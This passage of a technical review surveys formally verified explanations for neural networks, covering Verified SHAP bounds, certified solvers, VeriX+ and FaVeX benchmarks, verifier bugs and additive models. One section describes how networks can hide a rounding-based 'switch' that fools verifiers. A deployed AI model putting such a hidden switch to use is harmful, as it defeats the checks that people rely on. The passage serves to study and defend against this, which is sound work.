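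The looser bounds become less useful as the number of features grows, because the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average. If 60 features shared a difference about as large as the output, the average score would be less than 2% of the output. A range of plus or minus 10% would then be narrow enough to identify a few dominant features, but too wide to rank most of the others or even to determine whether they raise or lower the output. In a separate run on one Sonar input, the range narrowed to about 1.1% within 400 seconds.

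The program found no tight bounds on three other datasets, which concern hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and the popularity of online news (58). The difficulty depends on how irregularly the output changes as features are added. The number of features can't fully explain these failures, because Sonar has more. The size of the network can't either, because the hepatitis C network has only two hidden layers of eight neurons, compared with two layers of 32 for Sonar. On the mushroom data, running time grew only in proportion to the size of the network, up to 32,768 hidden neurons, presumably because the larger networks had learned much the same function. Users can spot a difficult case early, since the width of the first bounds strongly predicts how many groups the program will need.

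#### Exact for a chosen background

The scores are exact only for the chosen baseline or background data. The digit scores compare each patch with zeros, and the scores for tabular data compare each feature with 100 background rows. Other choices would give different scores that are equally exact, and may change which feature ranks first, as Hwang and colleagues found. For someone who wants scores for the full training data, the exact scores for the 100 rows are only an estimate.

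#### How good the estimators are

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with KernelSHAP and a newer estimator, TreeMSR, on three datasets with exact scores (Mushroom, Default and Auto). They increased the number of samples until each estimator ran out of memory and repeated every run 100 times. Neither estimator became as accurate as Verified SHAP.

A single run of KernelSHAP was much faster, though. With the largest number of samples that fitted in memory, it took about 3.5 seconds on Mushroom, 1.2 on Default and 3.5 on Auto, compared with 25, 133 and 316 seconds for the exact scores. Boetius and colleagues note that one run gives no indication of its own error, and that 100 runs take longer than Verified SHAP on Mushroom and Auto. But a user hardly needs 100 runs to see how much the scores vary, and ten would take about 35 seconds on Auto, a ninth of the time for the exact scores.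 Verified SHAP is worth the extra time when someone needs a proven range, such as to settle which of two features with similar scores ranks higher.

The exact scores may be most useful for choosing between estimators. In a further comparison, Boetius and colleagues used a single background row of feature averages and measured each estimator's squared error over 100 runs. LeverageSHAP, which samples feature sets differently from KernelSHAP, was the more accurate of the two, consistent with earlier tests on fewer features. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not shown. An estimator that does well on trees may therefore be a poor choice for a neural network.

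## Benchmarks of solvers on larger networks, and errors found in them

A solver that checks one query at a time can handle networks far too large to compile into a decision diagram. Researchers have used such solvers to prove explanations correct for image classifiers with up to 230,000 ReLU neurons. Most of these proofs cover only slight changes to a single image. They can be relied on only if the solver is correct and the program in use computes the same function as the network analysed.

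### Certified answers for binarized networks

Yang and colleagues tested their solver on 960 robustness queries from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. The networks classify 10-by-10 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and have 70 to 400 hidden neurons and up to 51,410 parameters. Each query concerns the images that differ from a test image in a few pixels, at most five. For 835 queries, the network assigns some of these images a different class, which a user can confirm by running the network on one of them. For the other 125, no such image exists, and the user has to trust the solver because a single run can't confirm this.

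Certification reduces how much the solver has to be trusted. The solver writes down every step of its reasoning, and a separate, simpler program checks the steps. Suppose the solver must find inputs that make the three-input neuron output 0. It may record the rule "A and B are not both 1". The checker assumes that both are 1, counts two true conditions out of A, B and not-C, and finds that the output would have to be 1. This contradicts the required output of 0, so the rule is correct. Yang and colleagues also proved their checker correct, down to its machine code.

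| Task | Time limit per query | Certified by Yang and colleagues | Certified by the best earlier tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no counterexample exists | 500 seconds | 124 of 125 (99%) | 77 of 125 (62%) |
| Estimate the number of counterexamples | 5,000 seconds | 827 of 960 (86%) | 41 of 960 (4%) |

The earlier tools were much better at finding answers than at certifying them. RoundingSat, for example, solved 123 of the 125 queries, but its checker confirmed only 67 within the time limit. When counting without certificates, the best earlier tool finished 816 queries and Yang and colleagues' counter finished 868. The 4% is mostly due to the size of the older certificates, which had to list the value of every auxiliary variable in a very large formula. Keeping each neuron as a single constraint removes most of those variables.

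A certificate for a count shows only that the counter listed all the solutions left after it added its random parity conditions. An unlucky choice of conditions can still produce a bad estimate, so the guarantee is still that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. The checker also starts from the formula, so it would not detect a mistake in translating the trained network into that formula.

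#### Would a simpler method have been enough?

The benchmark is a good way to compare solvers, but most of its queries don't need a solver. Of the 960 queries, 600 concern regions of only 5,051 images. The largest regions have about 75 million images, and the largest network needs about 51,000 additions per image. At a billion additions per second, a simple program would run that network on every image in such a region in about 64 minutes, within the 5,000-second limit. It could therefore have answered all 960 counting queries exactly. With fast operations on single bits, it would take minutes.

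Sampling would also do well on many of the counting queries. In the 2019 study, the average share of images with errors ranged from 10% to 39%, depending on the network and the number of flips. Taking the 18,400 draws calculated earlier requires about a second and would estimate such a share to within one percentage point. The counter's guarantee is much weaker, allowing any estimate from 12% to 40% if the true share is 22%. Sampling can't replace the solver for the 125 queries with no counterexample, because it can't prove that a share is exactly zero.

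The 2019 study also included 96 queries about fairness and planted triggers, with 2^66 or 2^96 possible inputs, which is far too many to try individually. Its tool, NPAQ, answered 91 of them within 24 hours each. For three fairness queries, reducing the allowed error from a factor of 1.8 to 1.1 increased the time from under 21 minutes to between three and nine hours. The estimates changed by less than 10%, so those under the looser setting were already more accurate than guaranteed. Yang and colleagues ran only the robustness queries, so their results don't show how well certification works on these larger input spaces.

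Timeouts can also make such a benchmark misleading about the networks. The 2019 study concluded that its most accurate network also had the most errors near test images. At five flips, that network had the highest average error rate of the four, 38.7%, but the average covered only 13 images because 17 of its 30 queries had timed out. At two flips, where every query finished, a less accurate network had the most errors.

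### Explanations for ordinary networks

The main line of work on networks with real-valued inputs began with *VeriX* (2022). It produces abductive explanations that hold within a neighbourhood of the input, in which each pixel outside the explanation may change by at most a stated amount.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. VeriX frees one pixel at a time and calls a verifier after each. VeriX+ tries to free half of the pixels in one call, and splits that half in two if the call fails. On one network for handwritten digits, this and a few smaller changes reduced the average time from 439 to 42 seconds. VeriX+ also uses bound propagation to estimate how much each pixel can lower the score of the predicted class, and frees the least influential pixels first. On one network for traffic signs, the new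 order reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

The six image networks are tiny, with only 20 ReLU neurons each, according to the layer listings in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. Three of the networks are convolutional, but their convolutional layers are linear, which makes them much easier to verify than ordinary convolutional networks.

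In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested much larger networks, the largest with 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. Their tool, FaVeX, reuses work from one verifier call in the next. For example, if the verifier has already found an image that the network nearly misclassifies, FaVeX starts from that image and changes only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 or 100 ReLU neurons, FaVeX took 14 to 48 seconds per explanation and was up to 16 times as fast as the method that VeriX+ uses.

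The table gives average results. The rows with 20 neurons come from VeriX+ and the others from FaVeX.

| ReLU neurons | Images | Change allowed per free pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 5% | 101–180 of 784 | 28–42 seconds |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 1% | 334–356 of 1,024 | 2.5–4.2 minutes |
| 20 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 466–554 of 1,024 | 4–6 minutes |
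| 100 | Digits | 20% | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | Digits | 25% | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | Digits | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The results for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset. De Palma and colleagues took that network from research on networks trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder.

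#### Pixels that the verifier could not decide

On the larger networks, many verifier calls reach their time limit of 60 seconds. When a call times out, the usual method keeps the pixel in the explanation, which is safe but may be unnecessary. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method took seven hours per image and returned 731 pixels on average. It didn't find a counterexample for any of these pixels, so it didn't show that any of them were needed.

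De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups. "Invariants" are pixels that can change without affecting the class, "counterfactuals" are pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample, and "unknowns" are pixels for which it ran out of time. When the program tests the next pixel, it lets the unknowns change as well as the invariants. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the time fell from seven hours to under two. Of the 733 pixels in the new explanations, 467 were counterfactuals and 266 were unknowns.

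This is more informative but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The proof still applies only if the counterfactual and unknown pixels, together 72% of the photograph, stay fixed. A counterfactual pixel may also matter only in combination with the other pixels that were free to change when the verifier tested it.

#### Small explanations and robust networks

The size of such an explanation depends heavily on how robust the network is. If no allowed change to the whole image alters the class, no pixel needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues leave these cases out of their averages. After they retrained a digit network on images designed to fool it, the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation rose from 4% to 52%, and the average size of the other explanations fell from 177 pixels to 128.

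Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrained network focuses on fewer, more important pixels. It may instead react less to small changes anywhere, and explanation size doesn't show which is true.

Explanation size can help detect inputs unlike those a network was trained on. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network photographs and traffic signs, the explanations were usually much larger than for digits. Size separated digits from traffic signs with a score of 98% and from photographs with a score of 93%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The network's confidence scored lower on both.

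#### Transformers

VeriX+ also works on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway, and its explanations took about six minutes and had 91 pixels on average. Another classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its explanations took 37 seconds and averaged 15 tokens (words or parts of words), but this average excludes every explanation of 50 tokens or more.

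For the reviews, the network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the proof covers small shifts in the numbers for words outside the explanation. These shifts may be too small to turn one word into another, so the proof doesn't necessarily show what happens if someone rewrites the review. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* mostly avoids this problem by letting each word outside the explanation change to any of its closest neighbours in a fixed list.

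Wu and colleagues say their method doesn't scale to large language models because the problem itself is difficult.

### Regions instead of lists of pixels

Other work replaces the list of fixed features with a formula that describes a region of inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) gets such a formula from a single solver call. The solver first proves that the statement "the input is exactly this one" contradicts "the network gives a different class". Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the input that still contradicts the second statement, so every input that meets this condition gets the same class.

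For the three-input neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, interpolation can return "A = 1 and B = 1" or the more general "at least two of A, B and not-C". The most specific possible result is the original input, which explains nothing. The result depends on the version of interpolation, and one version that Labbaf and colleagues tested always returned the original input.

The regions aren't limited to small changes, and they can show how features interact. For a network that predicts heart attack risk, some formulas relate age to cholesterol or blood pressure. An abductive explanation can only fix each feature at its current value.

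| Data | Features | Hidden neurons | Time per explanation | Inequalities in a typical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 seconds | 51 |
| Obesity | 15 | 40 | 0.3 seconds | 46 |
| Digits | 784 | 200 | 10 seconds | 209 |

Few people could read a formula with 51 inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues simplified the formulas for heart attack risk to about four inequalities, but this took 17 seconds per explanation. The same simplification didn't finish within two hours for the 50 inputs in either of the other two datasets. Their method also slowed sharply as they added layers to the network, while VeriX slowed only moderately.

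In most versions, every feature can move away from its original value. This shows that the regions extend in every direction but not how far, so a formula may cover many patients or hardly more than one.

#### Fixing the state of neurons

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the problem with deep networks. Every ReLU neuron is either active or inactive at the explained input. The paper's program can make the solver try those states first, which doesn't affect the guarantee. It can also fix some neurons in their states and add to the explanation the condition that they stay that way.

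The earlier example with p = ReLU(x) and r = ReLU(2x − 1) shows the effect of fixing neurons. The task was to prove that p − r never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are active at x = 0.8. Fixing them in that state makes the output x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x and adds the condition x > 0.5. The output is then below 0.5, so the proof needs no case split. But the proof covers only a quarter of the range, although the claim is true for all of it.

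If the program fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula within the region and the proof is easy, but the region may be very small. To keep it larger, Kolárik and colleagues look for a nearby input with a different class and do not fix the neurons whose state differs between the two inputs.

In reported tests on fully connected networks with 1 to 14 layers, the method was much faster than VeriX and the earlier space explanations, especially on deep networks, and its explanations were more general. However, the formulas remain large and complex, so readers need another tool to visualise them.

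### How much of the input space the proofs cover

The guarantee from VeriX+ covers a very small part of the input space. For the convolutional digit network, the explanation fixes 101 pixels and lets each of the other 683 vary by at most 5%. If each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, a pixel that isn't fixed can take at most 25 of them, so the explanation covers less than one in 10^930 of all possible images. By contrast, an explanation for the compiled network of Shi and colleagues fixed three pixels and covered an eighth of all possible images.

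Most possible images look like static, so the share of real images that an explanation covers matters more. This share, the sense of coverage used for Anchors, is also close to zero for VeriX+. Two handwritten 7s have strokes in slightly different places, so many pixels are black in one image and white in the other. A proof that allows changes of 5% for one 7 will therefore almost never apply to another. The three-pixel rule, by contrast, applies to any image that matches those pixels.

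Checking these small regions shows whether slight noise on the rest of the image could change the decision, which matters for a camera with an imperfect sensor. But it doesn't establish that the fixed pixels would be enough to produce the same decision in a different image.

Compiling only a neighbourhood has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues compiled regions that allow large changes to a few pixels, while VeriX+ allows slight changes to most pixels.

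### Comparisons with LIME and Anchors

Three of these studies compared proven explanations with sampling-based ones. *VeriX* tested explanations from Anchors for 100 digits and 100 traffic signs. It kept the pixels in each explanation, replaced the rest with parts of other images, and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. It made 1,000 replacements per explanation, and the class never changed for 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic-sign explanations.

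This result counts less against Anchors than it seems to, because even a rule with a precision of 99.9% has only a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and a rule that just meets Anchors' target of 95% has almost no chance. The explanations that passed are probably far more precise than Anchors promises. The test also used much larger changes than the VeriX guarantee covers.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds proven explanations faster by working on a smaller version of the network first. It compared this method with Anchors and SIS, another sampling-based method. Anchors and SIS were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. Like the solver tests of Anchors on tabular data, this test counts an explanation as a failure even if its only counterexample is extremely rare.

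Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ explanations were much smaller than those from LIME and Anchors but took longer to compute. The size comparison is hard to interpret because LIME and Anchors select whole patches of similar pixels, while VeriX+ selects single pixels. A few patches may contain more pixels and still be easier for a person to understand.

A user can also combine sampling-based explainers with exact verification. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* describes how to start with the words that LIME or Anchors selected and add the fewest others needed to make the explanation provably sufficient. The added words show how much was missing from the original explanation.

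### How these networks compare with deployed ones

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on a shared set of queries. According to De Palma and colleagues, the leading tools rely on fast bound propagation. FaVeX uses a verifier of this kind, so its running times are a reasonable guide to how well current methods can compute explanations.

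The competition's networks can be larger than those in the explanation studies because solvers give one answer per query instead of hundreds. In 2022, they included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 10,000 times as many as the largest network in FaVeX's tests.

Many image classifiers for phones have fewer than ten million parameters, and a network that scores loan applications can be much smaller. Proven explanations are already practical for tabular data and small networks, but they take an hour or more per image for image classifiers of a realistic size, even when the network was trained to be easy to verify. No exact method is close to practical for large language models.

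### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Yang and colleagues found one in their own solver while developing its certificates. For each neuron, the solver counts how many conditions are true. Once it has determined that the three-input neuron must output 0, it switches to the opposite conditions (not-A, not-B and C), at least two of which must hold. Because of the bug, it switched the conditions but not the list that determined when to update the count, so it counted wrongly and derived false conclusions. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal this bug, but the checker rejected the faulty steps.

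Tools in the verification competitions have reportedly given incorrect answers repeatedly. If one tool reports a property as proved and another finds a counterexample, anyone can run the network on the counterexample to see which tool is wrong. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample, so the number of known errors is a lower limit on the true number.

Certification is much less developed for ordinary networks. In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that no fully verified proof checker existed for the usual verification tools. VeriX+ and FaVeX depend on such tools, so their explanations are proven only if the verifier worked correctly.

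VeriX+ needed between about 210 and 980 verifier calls per explanation in one set of tests, but the guarantee for each explanation depends only on the last successful call. Each successful call covers all the pixels freed so far, so the last one covers every pixel that the final explanation leaves free. A user who doubts the result can repeat this one check with a different verifier. Errors in earlier calls can make the explanation larger than necessary, but they can't make it insufficient if the last successful call was correct.

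### When the running program differs from the proof

Even a correct proof may not hold for the program that runs, because computers round real numbers. Someone could hide a switch in a network using the earlier example, in which 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1 in single precision. The expression 1 − (1 + 2^24 − 2^24) is 0 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would treat the switch as permanently off. But in single precision the result is 1, and the switch is on.

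Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences in the precision and order of calculations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The order matters because subtracting 2^24 from itself before adding 1 gives the right answer even in single precision. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two computers, and a proof that accounts for rounding on one may not hold on the other.

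An honestly trained network is much less likely to have this problem. Rounding errors in single precision are usually tiny, so they change the class only when two scores are almost equal. A verifier can guard against this by requiring the winning score to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, calculated over every order in which the computer might do the additions. Solvers can also model the rounding directly, but Kolárik and colleagues note that this makes verification much harder.

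Strict binarized networks largely avoid rounding errors because their neurons add up whole numbers small enough for a computer to represent exactly. Batch normalization is a possible exception. If the running program still calculates it with floating-point numbers while the solver uses the equivalent whole-number threshold, their results could differ when a sum is almost exactly at the threshold.

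#### Quantized networks

Developers often quantize a trained network, rounding its weights to a few bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. This changes the network far more than ordinary rounding errors do. The three-input neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, so A = 0 and B = 0 guarantee an output of 0. Dropping the decimals from its weights and threshold changes the condition to A − C ≥ 0. This breaks the guarantee, because the new neuron outputs 1 when all three inputs are 0.

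*QVIP* showed that larger networks can lose their robustness in the same way. The safest approach is therefore to quantize first and then verify the quantized network, as *QVIP* does. Yang and colleagues hope to extend their certificates to quantized networks.

LIME, SHAP and Anchors can avoid both problems because they can query the program in use, including its rounding. But they lose this advantage if a developer explains the original network and then installs a quantized version on a phone.

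## Experiments with partial, probabilistic and built-in guarantees

A developer who can't get a proof about a whole large network can instead seek one that covers only some decisions or allows a few exceptions. Another option is to design the network from the start so that proofs take little computation. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on small datasets.

### A small network beside a large one

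Brassart and Simon, whose compilation times rose steeply with network size, propose compiling only small networks that work alongside a large one. Each network outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and the system's answer is the maximum of these outputs. If any small network outputs 1, the system answers yes, whatever the large network outputs.

Suppose the small network is the three-input neuron. When A, B and C are all 1, it outputs 1, and A = 1 and B = 1 are enough to guarantee that output. They therefore also guarantee that the system answers "yes", but the explanation may not be minimal for the system, because the large network might output 1 whenever A is 1. When all three inputs are 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the system could still answer "yes" because the large network might output 1. Proving a "no" would therefore require analysing the large network too.

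Other properties carry over to the system in the same way. If the diagram shows that the small network's output doesn't depend on gender, then changing the gender of an applicant whom that network accepts won't make the system reject them. Running the system twice would establish this for one applicant, but the diagram establishes it for every possible applicant whom the small network accepts.

The proofs cover only acceptances, although the people who most want an explanation are usually those who were refused. A lender could code "refuse" as 1 instead, but then nothing could correct a small network's wrong refusals. Brassart and Simon are working on a version that handles both answers.

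The experiments tested the idea on four tabular datasets. The table gives averages over 100 training runs with one small network, which was trained before the large one. The last column is derived from the reported figures, which imply that the test data contain about as many "no" cases as "yes" cases.

| Dataset | Share of the system's correct yes answers that the small network also gives | Share of "no" cases that the small network wrongly accepts | Share of the small network's yes answers that are wrong |
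|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94% | 26% | 24% |
| Diabetes | 87% | 32% | 32% |
| Titanic | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Compas | 75% | 28% | 37% |

The 94% is a share of correct yes answers, although Brassart and Simon describe it in their abstract as a share of decisions. The small network settles only about 55% of all cases on Adult and about 38% on Compas.

A decision that can be analysed can still be wrong. About a quarter of the small network's yes answers on Adult are mistakes, and the large network can't correct them. A proof that gender played no part in one of these mistaken answers is still valid, even though the answer is wrong.

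Training can make the small network more cautious by penalising a wrong yes more than a wrong no. On the diabetes data, raising this penalty from 2 to 10 increased the system's accuracy on "no" cases from 74% to 88% but reduced its accuracy on "yes" cases from 68% to 46%. Adding small networks makes the system less cautious. With three, coverage on Compas rose from 75% to 87%, and the share of "no" cases they wrongly accepted rose from 28% to 36%.

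#### Does the system keep its accuracy?

Brassart and Simon say that it does. In their main comparison, they use three small networks and a penalty of 2, and report the F1 score, which takes both kinds of error into account. The system scored 0.78 on Adult and 0.77 on Titanic, while a plain neural network scored 0.80 on both. On each of the other two datasets, the two models' scores were within 0.01 of each other. The gap on Adult was larger for the "no" cases, where the system got only 66% right, compared with 78% for the plain network.

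The setup with one small network, which produced the 94%, looks better. Its error rates imply an accuracy of about 81% on Adult, close to the plain network's, and a loss of about three percentage points on Titanic. The claim is therefore roughly right for that setup on three of the four datasets.

On Adult, however, the small network alone would be right in about 78% of cases, two or three percentage points less than the whole system. A user who accepts that loss could drop the large network and analyse every answer, including every "no". On Compas the loss would be between five and six points, so the large network is more useful there.

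It is also unclear whether the small network for Adult can be compiled. Brassart and Simon don't give its size, and Adult has more than four times as many inputs as the largest network whose compilation they timed. The 94% is therefore the share of correct yes answers for which proofs would be possible if the network could be compiled. That share is only an estimate from test data, and the proofs would not cover any no answers or any yes answers that come from the large network alone.

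### Explanations that allow a few exceptions

Unlike a strict abductive explanation, a probabilistic one has to preserve the output for only a share δ of its completions, which are the possible ways of filling in the features it doesn't fix. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* gives all completions equal weight, so for the neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, "A = 1" is enough when δ is 0.75.

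This share is the rule's precision. Anchors estimates precision from samples and, among the rules that meet the precision threshold, prefers those that apply to many inputs. The exact approach counts completions and looks for a set of features from which none can be dropped.

Allowing exceptions makes the search harder, because fixing one more feature can lower the share. Adding C = 1 to "A = 1" reduces it from 3/4 to 1/2. As a result, one pass over the features may no longer find a minimal set. With δ at 0.5, a program that tries to free A, then B, then C ends up with "B = 1". B could also be freed, because half of all eight inputs give an output of 1. But when the program tested B, C was still fixed at 1, and only a quarter of the completions gave that output. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports that such unnecessary features were rare in tests on decision trees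 and other simple classifiers.

Finding the smallest set is harder still, because it requires searching over sets and doing a count for each one. A decision diagram makes each count fast, so a single pass takes polynomial time. Without a diagram, the counts can be slow even for small binarized networks. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) compared strict explanations with ones that allow 1% exceptions, using networks that tell two handwritten digits apart.

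| Digits | Pixels, strict | Time, strict | Pixels, 99% | Time, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 s | 10.1 | 345 s |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 0.52 s | 9.0 | 126 s |
| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 0.50 s | 12.5 | 150 s |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 s | 12.0 | 28 s |

The explanations became 35% to 65% shorter, but took about 60 to 680 times as long to compute. For 0 and 8, eleven searches also ran out of time.

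Sampling could do much of this work faster. If 300 random completions of one fixed set of pixels produce no failures, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all completions fail.

For images, the 1% of exceptions is a more serious weakness than it sounds. Nearly all random completions look like static, so the exceptions could include every real digit with those pixel values. A strict explanation holds for all completions, including the real digits. That alone may justify the extra pixels, particularly as the strict version took about half a second.

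### Proven bounds inside an attribution score

*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVA, an earlier attempt to replace samples with bounds in attribution. EVA scores each patch of an image by how much it contributes to the risk of a wrong class. It uses bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on how far another class's score could exceed that of the predicted class, across all images within a set distance of the original. It then holds one patch fixed, recalculates the limit and takes the drop as the patch's importance.

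The upper limits before and after fixing a patch are both proven. If the limit after fixing it is negative, fixing that patch guarantees the predicted class within the chosen distance. The importance score is much less certain, because it is the difference between the two limits, which may be loose by different amounts. Suppose the true values are 2 before fixing the patch and 1 after, while the limits are 5 and 4.8. The true drop is 1, but the score is 0.2. Verified SHAP avoids this problem by enclosing each score between a lower and an upper limit.

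Tighter bounds improved EVA's results. Fel and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the bounds on handwritten digits, and the tightest gave the best results on all four of their measures of explanation quality. It took 1.29 seconds to produce 500 explanations, so the method is fast on small networks.

For a large photo classifier, Fel and colleagues sampled altered images, recorded the range of values these produced at an inner layer, and propagated bounds only from there to the output. They acknowledge that these bounds are no longer guaranteed, because images outside the sample may produce values outside the recorded range.

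### Reachable sets with a statistical margin

Conformal inference can preserve some guarantee when part of a calculation relies on samples. It adds a margin large enough to account for the inputs that were not sampled. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that now has a conformal inference mode. The verifier normally computes a reachable set, which contains every output that the allowed inputs can produce, but for some large networks this calculation never finishes.

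The new mode, described in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), trains a small network to imitate the large one. It computes the small network's reachable set by ordinary verification, measures the imitation error on random inputs, and enlarges the set to allow for that error. A poor imitation makes the set larger and less useful but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

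With at least 99.9% confidence, the enlarged set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the measurements. This guarantee took 9,230 random inputs per property, exactly the number needed if the second-largest measured error sets the margin. That margin is too small only if at most one of the 9,230 inputs is among the 0.1% of inputs with the largest errors, which has a probability of just under 0.1%.

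Tumlin and colleagues tried the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, allowing each input value to change by up to 1/255. They picked three of a benchmark's 72 properties at random, and all three passed in 111 to 132 seconds each. They present this as a demonstration that the method is feasible. They also describe using it for networks that outline the lungs in X-rays and are too large for exact analysis.

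A pass means the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, but up to 0.1% of inputs may have outputs outside that set, and some of those may be forbidden.

Plain testing gives the same assurance for a single property without an imitation network. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy the property, one can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs violate it. A reachable set is more useful for checking several properties of the same outputs, or for passing the outputs on to the next part of a system. The new mode is part of a verifier, but it gives the same kind of guarantee as sampling.

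### Networks built to be explained

A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results. It outputs one class if the total is at least 0 and the other otherwise. The smallest explanation is easy to find because the features can't affect each other's contributions.

Suppose the total is 3, and a verifier finds that four features could lower it by at most 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The program can free the first two, which together lower the total by at most 1.5, but freeing the third as well could lower it by 3.5 and change the class. Two features must therefore stay fixed, and no smaller explanation exists. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds such explanations with a logarithmic number of verifier queries, whereas an ordinary network can require exponentially many.

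These models can't represent an effect that depends on two features together. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) therefore add small networks that each take two or more features. They prove that finding the smallest explanation then becomes as hard as for ordinary networks, even if each of these small networks takes only a few features.

One way around this is to treat each part as if it had its own copy of a shared feature. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, changing a feature from 0 to 1 moves one part from −2 to 3 and another from 3 to −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature could safely be left free. With separate copies, both parts could be −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the program keeps the feature fixed. Its explanations are still proven sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary.

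The other way is to restrict which features interact, so that they fall into small separate groups. The program can then prove that its explanation is the smallest. Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tabular datasets, using models in which pairs of features interact. For comparison, they used the same verifier to run the usual method, which frees one feature at a time. The table gives averages for five of the datasets, with explanation size as a share of all features.

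| Dataset | Size, grouped method | Time, grouped method | Size, one at a time | Time, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 20% | 40 s | 32% | 22 min |
| German | 31% | 3.6 min | 66% | 51 min |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 21% | 12 min | 55% | 50 min |
| Adult | 20% | 14 min | 26% | 18 min |
| California housing | 16% | 50 s | 17% | 10 s |

The usual method seems to have often reached the one-hour time limit on the German and HELOC data, which probably explains part of the difference in size there.

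#### What the proofs leave out

Most of these guarantees allow numeric features outside the explanation to move by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is one year if people's ages have a standard deviation of ten years. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed the full range of values on the heart disease data, the average explanation from the method with separate copies grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

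Because the numeric features can barely change, an explanation can often leave them out. For one patient predicted not to have heart disease, the program returned five categorical features, including the type of chest pain and the resting ECG result. Refaeli and colleagues say that no explanation with four or fewer features exists for this patient, but they used the method with separate copies, which proves this only under its stricter definition. On the diabetes data, where an exhaustive search also finished for all 154 patients, that method's explanations averaged 0.82 features, compared with 0.62 for the true smallest ones. Many were empty because no allowed change altered the prediction.

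#### The cost in accuracy

On the California housing data, the model without interactions was right in 86.2% of cases, the grouped model in 87.8% and the model with all pairs in 88.9%. On heart disease, all three had the same accuracy. Including interactions increased computing time. An explanation for heart disease took about one second without interactions and three minutes with the grouped model.

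Refaeli and colleagues compared additive models with ordinary neural networks on only two datasets. The additive models were less accurate on both, scoring 72.7% versus 75.3% on diabetes and 83.6% versus 86.9% on heart disease. The differences are four patients out of 154 and two out of 61, so they could easily be due to chance. It is therefore still uncertain how much accuracy an additive structure loses, and the loss may be larger on images or text, which these tests didn't include.

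Letting larger groups of features interact can recover some accuracy, but the proofs soon become impractical. On bicycle rental data, moving from pairs to groups of up to four features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The program then finished only 32% of the explanations within an hour each, down from nearly all.
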